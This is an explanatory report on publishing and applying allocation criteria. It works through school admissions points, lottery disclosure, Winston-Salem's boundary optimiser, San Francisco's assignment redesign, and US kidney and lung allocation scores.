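A parent can check a score from this record by hand. A child who has a sibling at the school and lives 1.5 miles away, and whose family does not have a low income, gets 30 + 11.5 = 41.5 points. A low-income child gets at least 47, which is the score for one who lives 3 miles away and has no sibling there. To beat that score, the first child would have to live within 0.78 miles of the school. Few readers would work that out from the weights, so staff should print a few such comparisons beside them.

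The entry for dissent helps the board check at the next review whether the panel has already heard an objection. The record can give the argument and the number of votes without naming the members. A version number also shows which wording people saw when they commented. The American kidney exercise lost this information when it combined answers to two versions of a question.

### What the law requires of published algorithms

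England's School Admissions Code applies to school places whatever method the authority uses to allocate them. Laws about algorithms or AI have different scopes, and some exclude the simplest tools.

| Rules | Main requirements | Does a simple points or priority tool count? |
|---|---|---|
| France's code on relations between the public and the administration | A decision about a person must mention that an algorithm contributed. On request, the body explains the data, the settings and their weights in that person's case. Bodies with at least 50 staff publish the rules of their main algorithms online | Yes. The duty depends on using an algorithm for individual decisions, whether or not it is AI |
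| Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments publish a record of each tool's purpose, data and human oversight. The policy became mandatory for them in 2024, but not for councils or schools | Perhaps not. The standard is for AI and complex algorithms |
| The EU's AI Act | Systems that decide school admissions count as high-risk. Duties include risk management, documentation, human oversight and an entry in an EU database | Probably not, if people wrote all the rules and the software only carries them out |

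An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU duties to 2 December 2027 for school admissions and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The EU boundary could separate two tools that might admit exactly the same children. A district that sets its weights in a meeting would probably fall outside the Act, while one that uses a model trained on residents' choices, as the Pittsburgh food charity did, could fall inside it. The French test makes more sense for a refused family, because it depends on whether an algorithm helped to decide their case. None of these laws binds an American school district, but a district can still use the French list of disclosures as a guide.

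### Showing families their lottery numbers

Publication can also change what families do. New York kept its tie-break numbers secret until parents campaigned for their release. Since 2022, the city has shown each family its number before applications are due, partly to comply with the state's freedom of information law. According to *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), students see the number as soon as they open an application. Since 2024–25 they have also seen their estimated chance of an offer from each programme.

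The case for disclosure is that it helps families plan. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) cites Toronto, which replaced selective admission to specialised programmes with lotteries and did not disclose the numbers. Applicants then found their chances harder to predict. New York's approach can restore that predictability.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (Naghizadeh and Wang, 2026) shows that disclosure can improve or worsen the matches. For example, two families might be choosing between two schools, A and B, with one seat each. Each family can list only one school, and if both list the same one, the family with the better lottery number gets the seat.

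Suppose both families value a seat at A at 0.8 and a seat at B at 0.2. If their lottery numbers are secret, both list A, because a 50% chance of a seat worth 0.8 is better than a certain seat worth 0.2. One child ends up without a seat. If each family knows its lottery number, the family with the worse number lists B, and both children get seats.

Now suppose the first family only slightly prefers school A (0.55 for A and 0.45 for B), while the second strongly prefers it (0.95 and 0.05). If the numbers are secret, the first family lists B to avoid competing for A, and the second gets A, for a total value of 1.40. If the numbers are public and the first family has the better one, it takes A and gains 0.10, but the second family drops from 0.95 to 0.05, so the total is 0.60. That happens half the time, so the average total falls to 1.00.

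Naghizadeh and Wang prove their main results for lists of one school, in a model where priority depends only on the lottery. Their simulations suggest the same problem persists with longer lists. They did not measure what happened to New York's students, so the paper shows only that harm is possible. The effect is probably weaker in New York now, because families applying for entry from autumn 2025 onwards can list as many programmes as they like. But no family can research all of the roughly 900 high school programmes, so most still have to choose which to include.

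In the model, telling families only roughly where they stand can leave more students without a place than telling them nothing or telling them exactly. A family that sees its exact number but can't interpret it may act as if it had only a rough idea, which is a good reason to show the chance of an offer beside the number.

A district outside New York State may be free to choose when to show families their numbers. Showing them early carries little risk if families can list many schools, but a district that limits them to three has more reason to wait until applications close. Either way, it should give each family its number by the day of the offers, so that parents can check the result.

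### Gaming and privacy

Dishonest families can learn from published criteria what to fake, and some may borrow a relative's address. England's Code lets an authority withdraw an offer that a family obtained through a fraudulent or intentionally misleading application. If the child has already started at the school, the authority must consider how long the child has been there.

Keeping the criteria secret would not prevent gaming, because well-connected parents would still learn what counts. The district can do more by choosing measures that are hard to fake, such as those based on records it already holds, and by avoiding sharp cut-offs. In the model record, moving from 0.71 to 0.70 miles adds only 0.08 points on the distance scale, but it also makes a child eligible for 20 reserved seats. Staff should check addresses most carefully near that cut-off.

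Families can also respond lawfully to the same rule by renting a flat near a popular school, but only some can afford to. Local Government Lawyer's *Government to consult on changes to School Admissions Code* reports that ministers accept that access to good schools should not depend on household income or local house prices. A district can reduce the advantage by giving distance less weight or leaving more seats to the lottery. Better fraud checks will not help, because renting near a school is legal.

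Staff can publish a rule without revealing anything about any one child, but they should merge very small groups when publishing results, because those can reveal information about individual children. They should give each lottery number only to the family concerned.

A published list of criteria can also protect privacy, because it limits what officials have reason to ask. England's Code allows extra forms only when the answers bear directly on the criteria. It bars questions about parents' criminal convictions, marital status or first language, and mostly bars authorities from considering reports of a child's past behaviour. In November 2026, *‘Back-door selection’ fears as DfE roped into admissions row* (Dyson, 2026) reported that government officials feared some councils were breaking the rules by collecting detailed behaviour records. Behaviour could then become a criterion that no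 parent had seen or had a chance to oppose. Parents in the imaginary district could ask which entry in the record justifies each question on a form.

### Unusual cases

Fixed criteria will sometimes produce a result that nobody would defend. A child may lose a home after the address date, or one twin may get the last seat and the other be turned away. Officials with full discretion could correct these cases, but they could also favour people they know. The usual solution is to keep the criteria fixed and write a separate procedure for exceptions.

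In England, infant classes can't have more than 30 pupils per teacher, but the School Admissions Code has a closed list of children who may take a class over the limit, including the twin of an admitted child and a child whom the authority refused by mistake. Parents can also appeal against any refusal to an independent panel, and the authority can't restrict their grounds for appeal. The list helps ensure that similar cases are treated alike, and the appeal allows for cases nobody foresaw, though it probably favours parents who argue well.

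The rules should also cover mistakes. Katholiek Onderwijs Vlaanderen's *Het oprichten van een disfunctiecommissie in het kader van een aanmeldingsprocedure* gives Flemish schools a table for handling complaints about enrolment. If a school wrongly removed a child from the list, the committee upholds the complaint. If parents put their choices in the wrong order, it rejects the complaint, because the brochure explained the order. Entering the wrong date of birth may be a common mistake, so the schools should agree on a standard answer in advance. A district should check the rule about the order of choices against its own brochure, since parents who read little Dutch or English may not have understood the explanation.

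An exception procedure can also fail through delay. Every English council must have a Fair Access Protocol, approved by a majority of local schools, for vulnerable children who can't find a place during the school year, such as those who are homeless or care for a relative. Once the council and schools agree to consider a child under the protocol, they have 20 school days to find a place. Ordinary applications during the year should get an answer within 15. Yet *In-year admissions* (Dyson, 2026) found children who had waited more than 100 days for a decision on where they would go to school.

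The imaginary district could name the official responsible for each deadline and give the child a temporary place if the official misses it. It should also publish how many exceptions it granted, on which grounds and how long each took, combining small counts. If eight families in a year get exceptions on the same ground, the panel can add that ground to the next version of the criteria so that later families don't have to request an exception.

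## A full case: redrawing school boundaries in Winston-Salem

Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools (WS/FCS), a North Carolina school district with more than 50,000 students, redrew the boundaries of 67 schools between 2023 and 2026. It used surveys, public meetings and an optimiser (software that searches possible maps). The team that built the optimiser found that residents' survey answers had made almost no difference to the maps.

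### The grant and its aims

The old boundaries dated from 1993, according to WS Chronicle's *WS/FCS requesting feedback on proposed residential zones* (2025). Families can apply to schools outside their zone, but about two thirds of students attend the school assigned to their address.

In October 2023 the district won a two-year federal planning grant of $943,688. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Fostering Diverse Schools Demonstration Grants Program*, the money supports voluntary efforts to make schools more socioeconomically diverse. The district had therefore accepted that aim before it consulted residents. Residents could advise on how to pursue it, and the school board would decide. Diaz (2023), in *WS/FCS will use federal grant to update attendance zones*, reports that Effie McMillian, the district's chief equity officer, told the board this at the start.

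Staff spent the first months analysing the existing zones. They found a balanced mix of incomes at only 24 schools and classed nearly 70% of schools as socioeconomically segregated, as WFDD's *WS/FCS to seek community input on diversifying schools with new residential zones* (2024) reports. Families zoned for one middle school, Jefferson, had a median income of more than $100,000, nearly five times the median at Winston-Salem Preparatory Academy.

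### Six options in a survey

Between April and December 2024 more than 10,000 people took part, twice McMillian's original target. WS/FCS's *Fostering Diverse School Project Team* names Urban Strategies, a national nonprofit, as the organisation in charge of engagement. Residents could attend listening sessions in English or Spanish or leave a message on a hotline, and a public dashboard showed which groups had replied. Over 8,400 people answered a survey that asked them to rank six factors for deciding which schools students should attend.

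*A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* describes what happened to the answers. McMillian and Frank Pantano, another leader of the project at the district, wrote the paper with researchers from Northeastern University, Georgia Tech and other universities, so it is not an independent evaluation.

| Option in the survey | How the team used it |
|---|---|
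| A school close to home | A goal, weighted by the survey |
| Social and economic diversity | A goal, weighted by the survey |
| Moving up with most of the same classmates | A goal, weighted by the survey |
| A school that is neither too full nor too empty | A limit on enrollment |
| The school's academic performance grade | Left out |
| Specialty programmes and extracurricular activities | Left out |

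Respondents ranked academic performance first most often, and those at many schools also ranked programmes highly. The team left both out because they are not fixed features of a school. The district chooses which programmes a school offers, and a school's intake can affect its grade and the resources that parents attract to it. Safety also came up often in open comments. The team had kept it off the list because research had found that parents sometimes use "safety" as code for racial preferences, and because the team had no standard data on safety.

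There are strong reasons to leave out school performance. New boundaries change who attends a school, which can change its grade, so a map drawn around today's grades could soon be out of date. Places at the highest-graded schools are also limited, so giving one child a place usually takes it from another. Leaving out safety is harder to defend, because some parents may have meant a dangerous road, which a map can avoid. Asking parents what they meant would have separated this concern from others. The survey also presented all six options together, although the one that most people put first had no effect on the optimiser. The district could have asked about school quality in a separate question and sent the answers to the board, which can act on them.

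### Widening the measure of disadvantage

To balance schools, the optimiser needed data on which students came from families of low socioeconomic status (SES). Privacy rules prevented the team from seeing individual free-lunch records, so it used census data to classify just under 300 neighbourhoods instead. For each neighbourhood, the team converted five figures to a common scale and averaged them: median income, home ownership, and the shares of adults with a degree, people who speak only English, and two-parent households. It classed the bottom third of neighbourhoods, where about 40% of students lived, as low-SES.

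When the team showed the results to the district, they found that the index had missed some poor rural areas, particularly ones with many low-income White students. Schools there served enough poor children to qualify for federal Title I funding.

For example, suppose an area's income is 1.0 standard deviations below the district average and its education 0.6 below, but home ownership is 0.8 above, English 0.9 above and two-parent households 0.4 above. The five figures average 0.1 above, so the area looks slightly better off than average, although its families have low incomes.

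The team added two more indexes, one using income alone and the other using income and education. An area now counted as low-SES if it fell in the bottom third on any of the three. The invented area would score −1.0 and −0.8 on the new indexes, and either score would probably be low enough to qualify. Under the wider definition about 50% of students were low-SES, and the results matched the schools' Title I status more closely.

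This was a reasonable correction, because the team checked it against an existing benchmark. But it also changed what a criterion meant, and staff and researchers made the change without a vote by residents. WS/FCS's *Fostering Diverse Schools*, a 2024 FAQ page, listed the factors as income, education, home ownership and single-parent households. It didn't mention language or the rule that one low index out of three was enough. The wider definition can also hide differences between schools. If half of all students count as disadvantaged, a school full of the poorest children can look the same as one whose families are only somewhat below average.

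### From rankings to weights

The optimiser used separate weights for each school. To calculate them, the team took the rankings given by the school's students, parents and staff, and looked only at the order of closeness, diversity and classmates. Someone who ranked performance first, programmes second and closeness third therefore counted as a first-place vote for closeness. A school's weight on each goal was the share of first-place votes that goal received.

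More than half the respondents were White, compared with about a third of students, so the team reweighted the replies at each school by race, using the method described earlier. The team would have preferred to correct by income, which mattered more to the project, but the district had no income data on its families. The team also limited the influence of anyone connected with more than three schools, such as staff who support several, to that of someone connected with three.

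First-place shares leave out how much parents value anything other than their first choice. If every parent at a school put closeness first and diversity a near second, diversity would get a weight of zero at that school. The question also gave no distances, so a parent who chose "close to home" might have meant half a mile or ten miles.

### What the optimiser minimised

The optimiser assigned about 1,500 small areas at each school level to schools, and tried to make a total penalty as small as possible:

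Penalty = sum, over every goal and school level, of (calibration × score on that goal)

A lower score was better on each of the four goals:

- **Distance.** For each school, the miles that students in its new zone would drive to it, divided by the miles the same students would drive to their old schools.
- **Diversity.** The gap between a school's share of low-SES students and the average for its level. Any gap under 15 percentage points counted as 15, so the optimiser concentrated on the most unbalanced schools.
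- **Classmates.** The number of schools at the next level to which a school sends students. If an elementary school feeds two middle schools, it scores 2.
- **Compactness.** The number of neighbouring areas that the map puts in different zones, which discourages ragged shapes.

The optimiser multiplied each school's scores on the first three goals by that school's weights. Compactness was not in the survey and had no school weights.

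These scores come in different units, so the team ran the optimiser on each goal alone, measured how much the scores typically moved, and scaled the goals so that typical changes in each counted about equally. This tied the weights to a range of score changes, though respondents had not seen that range when they answered.

The optimiser also had to meet limits, including the three described earlier on drives, connected zones and enrollment. No student's drive could more than double. A school could move further from the average mix only if it stayed within 15 points of it. A school's enrollment could not exceed the larger of its building's capacity and the current number of students in its zone, or fall below 85% of the smaller. A school built for 600 with 700 students in its zone could have between 510 and 700, so this limit alone did not require the optimiser to relieve overcrowding.

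### Equal weights and survey weights

The team ran the optimiser with equal weights on the goals and with the survey weights, 30 times each from different random starting points. The averages were nearly identical. The segregation measure is a standard index from 0 to 1, where 0 means every school has the same mix of low-SES and other students. A feeder link is a pair of schools where one sends students on to the other.

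| | Current map | Equal weights | Survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elementary:** average drive | 2.20 miles | 2.12 miles | 2.12 miles |
| Segregation | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Feeder links to middle schools | 59 | 63 | 65 |
| Students rezoned | | 16.2% | 16.3% |
| **Middle:** average drive | 3.35 miles | 3.07 miles | 3.08 miles |
| Segregation | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Feeder links to high schools | 38 | 32 | 32 |
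| Students rezoned | | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| **High:** average drive | 4.03 miles | 3.94 miles | 3.94 miles |
| Segregation | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Students rezoned | | 12.9% | 13.5% |

Schools could still differ even though the averages were similar, because the weights were meant to apply to each school separately. The team therefore checked whether schools that gave diversity more weight became more balanced, and made similar comparisons for distance and classmates. The correlations were small and statistically insignificant, as they were when the optimiser ignored the survey.

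*A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* suggests that geography and the limits on the maps left little room for respondents' preferences to affect the boundaries. Respondents at schools with many low-SES students tended to want integration most, but many of those schools are close together in the middle of the city, so any zone within a reasonable drive would contain much the same families. The team calls this an enduring unfairness and has been looking at other remedies, such as new magnet schools, which draw students from across a district with special programmes.

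Another reason is probably that two schools share each boundary. If families at one want integration and families at the other want short drives, the boundary can't match both sets of weights.

The optimiser could change the maps substantially. When it optimised for diversity alone, segregation in middle schools fell from 0.57 to 0.41, while the average drive rose to 3.40 miles and feeder links rose from 38 to 54. So the choice of goals mattered a great deal, but the differences between residents' weights did not.

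The team warns against concluding that residents' input has no bearing on boundaries. It gives philosophical reasons for including people's views, and says weights might matter in another district, under different limits or with another way of calculating them. The second point is fair, because this was one district and one formula. The philosophical argument is a reason to ask residents, but it doesn't show that this survey worked. Before sending a survey, a district can test whether the answers could change the map by inventing extreme ones for a few schools, such as all the weight on diversity and then all of it on distance. If the map doesn't change, the district should ask residents about something else, such as the limits.

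### How feedback changed the model

Feedback did change the model when the team turned it into a limit. After seeing early results, a member of the district's staff asked whether the optimiser could still improve diversity and travel without increasing feeder splits, where a school's students divide between several schools at the next level. The team added that rule. The limit on making schools more segregated also came out of discussions with the district.

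The steering committee of school board members and other community leaders influenced how the team drew the areas that the optimiser moved around. The district already had nearly 800 planning areas, which it had drawn about 13 years earlier, partly along the old school boundaries. The committee did not want to "use old pieces to make something new", so the team cut up the old areas along census lines and merged the fragments into about 1,500 more compact ones.

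One staff member's question constrained the maps more than 8,400 survey replies did, because it led to a limit that the optimiser couldn't break. "Community-driven" here includes district staff, whom the team counts as part of the community that shaped the model. Residents could also influence limits if a district asked them, for instance, how much longer a child's drive to school may become.

### Three draft maps

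In February 2025 WS/FCS published three drafts. Map A was optimised mainly for diversity, and Maps B and C for all four goals, with the rule against more feeder splits. Map B allowed longer drives for some students, which made slightly more integration possible. Map C changed less. The team had checked that longer drives did not fall mainly on one racial or income group.

McMillian had told the board the previous June that people needed to see "that their voice was heard and that it impacted the decisions", according to WS/FCS's *Board of Education Wrap-Up* (2024). With the drafts, residents had something specific to change. Old Gold & Black, a student newspaper, reported that parents worried about longer routes, separated friends and whether the maps would deliver the promised diversity. All three drafts would have changed schools for some children in Clemmons, a village southwest of the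 city, according to the Clemmons Courier's *School system presents redistricting plans, sets dates for community feedback sessions* (2025).

After more than 2,700 comments, WS/FCS announced its first revisions and listed them by area:

- Parts of Clemmons went back to Clemmons Middle and West Forsyth High, because the drafts had greatly increased some families' drives.
- Some areas went back from Reynolds High to Parkland High, to leave room at Reynolds for students who choose its special programmes.
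- Some neighbourhoods went back to Whitaker Elementary, to shorten drives.
- Two elementary schools with new locations got boundaries that suited families living near them.
- A neighbourhood in Kernersville that the drafts had split became whole again.

This list is much better evidence of influence than the survey, since residents can match each change with a complaint. But three of the five changes returned areas to their old schools. People comment most readily on a draft map when it would rezone their own address. Residents of Lochurst, a neighbourhood in Pfafftown, sent the board a petition against their own rezoning, *Constitutional Rights Implication and Impacts of Proposed Rezoning for Lochurst*. Families in the middle of the city who wanted integration had no new boundary to object to, because the drafts hardly changed their schools.

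By June 2025 the district had a single revised draft, which rezoned about 12% of students (Diaz, 2025, *WS/FCS to seek feedback on revised residential boundary changes next week*). The optimiser had rezoned about 24% when run for diversity alone and 17% when run with the survey weights.

### The vote and the final figures

The board was originally due to vote in August 2025. Instead, a committee reviewed the maps late that year and asked staff for a plan to put them into effect. By then the district had heard from over 18,200 people. On 12 May 2026 the board approved the new boundaries by six votes to three. Diaz, in *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year*, reports that some members doubted whether the district could manage the change while recovering from a financial crisis. Pantano replied that keeping the old boundaries would be harder because they required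 extra routes and drivers.

WS/FCS's *Board of Education Wrap-Up* from April 2026 gives the expected results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Student addresses in a new zone | 11.7% |
| Average length of a bus route | 1.19 miles shorter |
| Feeder splits | 31% fewer |
| Socioeconomic diversity | 5.1% better |

These figures are hard to compare with the optimiser's results. Miles saved on bus routes are different from miles saved per student, and the wrap-up does not define the 5.1%. When the team set the optimiser only to keep classmates together, the best possible map cut feeder links from 97 to 70, or by 28%. The district's 31% must therefore come from a different way of counting, newer student data or looser limits.

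The optimiser's figures also assume that every student attends the school their address assigns, though about a third do not. Schools will probably change more slowly than the maps, because current students can stay where they are. The 2024 page listed this option without mentioning transport. Under the adopted plan, families who choose it must provide their own transport, which is much easier with a car and a flexible job. According to *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families* (Montgomery, 2026), notices are due by 1 October and families' answers by 1 November, for boundaries that take effect in 2027–28.

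### Did the aims shift?

The district described the purpose of the project several times, and the wording changed:

| When | Aims as WS/FCS stated them |
|---|---|
| 2024, WS/FCS questions page | Increase socioeconomic diversity and make transport more efficient |
| February 2025, WS/FCS on the draft maps | More efficient routes, less overcrowding and under-enrollment, consistent feeder patterns, more diversity |
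| Spring 2025, WS/FCS on the revisions | Increase diversity and transport efficiency, while easing crowding and keeping classmates together |
| Late 2025, committee review | Ease overcrowding, fill emptier schools, shorten bus routes, make feeder patterns consistent, save money |
| May 2026, approval | "Necessary maintenance", with shorter routes, fewer split groups and more diversity |

The late 2025 entry comes from WS/FCS's *Board of Education Wrap-Up* for that meeting, and the last entry comes from the *Wrap-Up* for the vote. The project's emphasis moved from diversity toward transport, though less completely than the first and last rows alone suggest. In late 2025 the list of expected benefits left out diversity, but the same page described the old zones as "less diverse" and gave the 5.1% figure.

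However, transport was one of the two aims from the beginning, and diversity was still among the results the district reported at the vote. Diversity was also listed last in February 2025 and first again a few weeks later. These documents give no reason for the changes in wording, which could reflect different writers, the district's money problems, or an attempt to win votes on the board.

They also don't show that anybody changed the optimiser's weights to match the new wording. The clearest change is that the plan shrank, from about 17% of students in the survey-weighted run to 11.7% of addresses. A smaller plan lets more families keep their school but leaves less scope for integration. "Disrupt as few families as possible" had effectively become a criterion, though it was not one of the six options in the survey. The 2024 page did promise to minimise disruption, but the district never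 asked residents how much diversity or shorter travel they would give up for it.

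## What happens to agreed criteria after adoption

Winston-Salem's new school boundaries don't apply until 2027–28, so nobody can yet tell whether they will shorten bus routes and mix incomes as much as the district expects. The longer histories of San Francisco's school assignment system and the American rules for allocating kidneys and lungs show how agreed criteria fare once a public body has to apply them.

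### San Francisco's long redesign

San Francisco began matching children to schools by software in 2011. Its neighbourhoods were segregated, so schools that served only their own neighbourhood were segregated too. Under the new system, families ranked schools anywhere in the city, and the software combined their lists with the district's priorities. By 2018 the schools had become less diverse, many were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, and the school board had voted to redesign the system.

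In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) looked for the reasons by examining the district's policy documents, interviews with 13 parents, 128 online posts by people who had used the system, and 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. The designers had assumed that families would know what they thought of every school and would list schools in their true order of preference. Finding out about schools took far more effort than the designers had expected. Many parents also distrusted the system and tried to outguess it, although in theory they had nothing to gain by doing so.

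Every household that gave its background included someone with a degree, and nine of the 12 included someone with a graduate degree. If these parents found the system stressful and opaque, families with less time and education probably found it harder still. The sample is too small to show how much each problem added to segregation.

From 2019 the district worked with researchers on a replacement that had three goals: diversity, proximity, and predictability, meaning that families would know in advance where their child was likely to go. In 2020 the board approved a policy under which each family would choose from the schools in its zone rather than from the whole city.

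Lo, Mentzer and colleagues published their analysis in November 2026, and the economist Alvin Roth reproduces the abstract in a blog post (Roth (2026), in *School choice in San Francisco*). The researchers used past applications to estimate how families choose schools, then simulated assignments under different rules. Zones with reserved seats put fewer children from racial minorities in high-poverty schools and kept journeys short, but gave families less choice. City-wide choice with reserved seats and a priority for living nearby could reduce segregation further, but made the result harder to predict. No policy was best on every goal. Simple indices of an area's segregation predicted the average trade-offs but missed important differences, which suggests that a district can't choose between such policies from a map alone.

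On 13 October 2026 the board changed direction and voted to replace the current system, which parents call the lottery, with assignment by neighbourhood. After six years, the zone policy had still not replaced the lottery. Under the new proposal, every family would be guaranteed a seat at an elementary school near home, no matter when it applied, and could still apply to city-wide programmes such as language schools. The district says it is making the change because families found the lottery complicated and unpredictable. It plans to work out the details at meetings in schools and neighbourhoods, held in many languages, before a final vote on 13 April 2027. The new system would start with children who enrol in 2028–29.

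This plan serves predictability and proximity. The district's introduction to the plan promises investment in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved, but doesn't mention diversity. Better schools and mixed schools are separate aims, and a district can achieve either without the other. It is unclear whether neighbourhood assignment would increase segregation, because free choice had left many schools more segregated than the areas around them. The effect depends on where the district draws the boundaries and which families leave for city-wide programmes. The researchers' simulation could help estimate it before April, so that families would know what they were being asked to accept.

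Most children who start kindergarten in autumn 2028 were born in 2022 or 2023, after the board approved the zones, so many of their parents had no reason to follow the debate. School criteria can lose support simply because new families replace those who agreed on them. This is a strong reason to review the criteria on a fixed date, even when nobody is complaining.

### Ten years of work on kidneys

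American kidney policy was revised more slowly, and the revision was more settled. *Voices in the Code* (Robinson, 2022) tells its history. Before 2014, the rules relied heavily on waiting time, so a young patient could receive a kidney that would soon wear out while an elderly patient received one that would have worked for decades longer.

In 2004 the kidney committee of OPTN, the network that sets organ policy, started a review. Most members were transplant professionals, but patients and donors' relatives also had seats. The committee published its ideas, held public hearings and took written comments. A separate scientific registry simulated the effects of each draft.

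One early proposal ranked patients by "life years from transplant", the extra years that a patient could expect to gain from a particular kidney:

Life years gained = expected years with the transplant − expected years without it

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 more years with the kidney and 20 without it, a gain of 15 years. If a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with it and 6 without it, a gain of 6, the younger patient would rank higher on this measure. Many people objected that the formula lowered older patients' priority. Others found it hard to understand and doubted that it could accurately predict one person's survival.

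The committee gave up that formula. In 2011 it suggested giving the best fifth of kidneys to the patients expected to survive longest, and prioritizing patients within 15 years of the donor's age for the rest. Federal officials pointed to the law against age discrimination, and the committee dropped the age matching too.

The final version kept the rule for the best fifth of kidneys and allocated the others mainly by waiting time. It also gave much more priority to patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. It counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a hospital had registered the patient years later, which helped Black patients in particular because hospitals had often registered them late. OPTN's board approved the rules in 2013, and they took effect in December 2014.

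Robinson credits four practices for the result: participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. People could see how a draft would affect patients like them and later check whether the forecast was right. This account is convincing, but the content of the rule must have helped too. The final version took much less away from older patients than the first proposal, so it would probably have met less resistance however the committee had reached it. The slow pace also had a drawback, because the old rules stayed in use for ten years after the review began.

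### The lung score and the federal pause

OPTN began allocating lungs by a composite score in March 2023. Monitoring soon found that transplant rates had fallen for patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs from fewer donors, and OPTN gave these patients more points that September. In a public comment to OPTN, Neeraj Sinha wrote that the simulations had underestimated the harm.

A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that the score appears to have improved access for short patients, women and some patients with sensitive immune systems. It also points to longer journeys and more out-of-sequence allocation. Local organ agencies are supposed to offer each organ to patients in ranked order, but in out-of-sequence allocation they skip down the list, for example to place a lung before it deteriorates. One member of OPTN's lung committee calculated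 that offering a lung to the first 20 patients in turn could take 11 hours, which helps explain why agencies skip.

HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the system, treated this as a threat to every organ's rules. In July 2025 it paused all new policy work on scores of this kind until OPTN made meaningful progress on out-of-sequence allocation (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). The pause delayed the kidney and heart scores, whose weights hundreds of people had helped discuss. By January 2026 a working group had produced three draft proposals (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026). One of them, a definition of what counts as an offer, was still waiting to go out for public comment in August.

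In October 2025 OPTN's board asked the lung committee to change the lung score as well. The committee had been planning further help for patients with blood type O. The board wanted the committee to simplify allocation first, arguing that a fairer ranking would achieve little if agencies did not follow it.

HRSA's representatives gave these reasons at the committee's meeting on 17 November, according to OPTN (2025):

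- About 15% of lungs had gone out of sequence in 2024, and skipping had affected around 90% of patients on the waiting list.
- Compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it had changed little.
- Breaches exposed OPTN to legal claims, and the costs diverted money from patients.
- OPTN had adopted a score partly because it is easy to adjust when problems appear.

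The regional comparison is the best evidence that the score contributed to the problem, though these regions also differ in other ways. Committee members replied that out-of-sequence allocation had already been falling for two months without a rule change. They also had board-approved efficiency measures that had not yet been put into effect. In their simulations, all three options slightly reduced transplants for children.

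Four days earlier, the committee had discussed an alternative plan that combined those approved measures with a network-wide effort on compliance and a short trial of more points for closeness (OPTN, 2025). So the members were open to some changes in the score but disliked making this one in a hurry.

Twelve members voted to change nothing while monitoring continued. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine chose a 15% weight on closeness with a new distance scale, and three abstained. On 20 November the board adopted that option as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). Some board members doubted that the recent improvement would last once agencies felt less closely watched.

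### What changed in the score

Besides raising the weight on closeness from 10% to 15%, OPTN adopted a new distance scale, which mattered at least as much. The formulas published by OPTN give a patient these points for distance from the donor's hospital:

| Distance in nautical miles | Old points (out of 10) | New points (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 |
| 250 | 8.65 | 12.90 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
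| 700 | 7.90 | 8.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |

Under the old scale, a patient 400 miles from a donor scored 1.25 points more than one 1,000 miles away. The gap is now 9 points, about seven times as large, although the weight on closeness rose only from 10% to 15%. Nine points is nearly twice the maximum for a hard-to-match blood type. Someone who heard only about the change in weight would badly underestimate its effect on patients far from donors.

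In the simulations, this option cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but by less than the simulation's margin of error. Patients in the western United States probably have more to lose from a rule that penalises distance. A study of 3,917 lung candidates, reported in RT Magazine, found fewer donors effectively available there than in parts of the Midwest and South.

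### Was the committee overridden?

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote to HRSA and OPTN on 24 February, with the support of 17 other organisations, to complain that the committee's unanimous recommendations "appear to have been overridden". The foundation asked when public comment would open, when the change would take effect, how expert advice had informed the decision and what evidence justified it. It got an acknowledgement but no answer, so it resent the letter through OPTN's formal complaints route (Lung Transplant Foundation).

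The minutes largely support the complaint. Nobody on the committee voted for a change when "no change" was available, and the board made one anyway. But the letter leaves out the second vote, in which the committee picked the best of the three options, and the board chose that one. Naming a fallback probably protected some patients, since other versions looked worse for children or for waiting-list deaths, but it also made the committee's main advice easier to reject. A residents' panel in the same position should vote separately on whether to make a change and on which option is the best fallback, as this committee did, and publish its reasons for both.

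OPTN's use of the emergency procedure is harder to defend. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, 168 days after the vote. Public comment then ran from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN (2026)), a little over six weeks. OPTN could have held the whole comment period between the vote and the change. Sinha argued in his comment that the six-month gap was evidence against an emergency.

Earlier consultation might also have improved the rule. Sinha suggested that, if OPTN kept the extra points for closeness, it should take them only from the priority for children, not from every medical criterion. The directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital pointed out that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. OPTN's analysts could have simulated Sinha's suggestion and checked the directors' claim before May.

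By June nearly 350 people had sent comments through the foundation's website, which offered a ready-made letter that took a minute to send (Lung Transplant Foundation). That total is better evidence of how well the opponents had organised than of how patients in general felt. For two weeks visitors to OPTN's site couldn't see new comments, until a board member asked why and staff traced the problem to a page error (OPTN (2026)).

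### Monitoring against the agreed aims

OPTN's monitoring plan usefully treats August 2025 to early May 2026, when agencies knew that HRSA was watching them, as a separate period. If analysts compared the months after the change with early 2025, they might credit the new weights with an improvement that scrutiny had already produced. The plan also breaks down transplants and deaths by age, blood type, height and region, and commits OPTN to giving the committee figures every month.

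There is no agreed level of harm at which OPTN would reverse the change, so each side can interpret the same figures differently. In November, a committee member asked whether OPTN could undo the change if a group of patients suffered within two months, and was told that OPTN could withdraw the policy or adjust another part of it. In June, a board member was still asking for a public dashboard showing out-of-sequence allocation for lungs alone.

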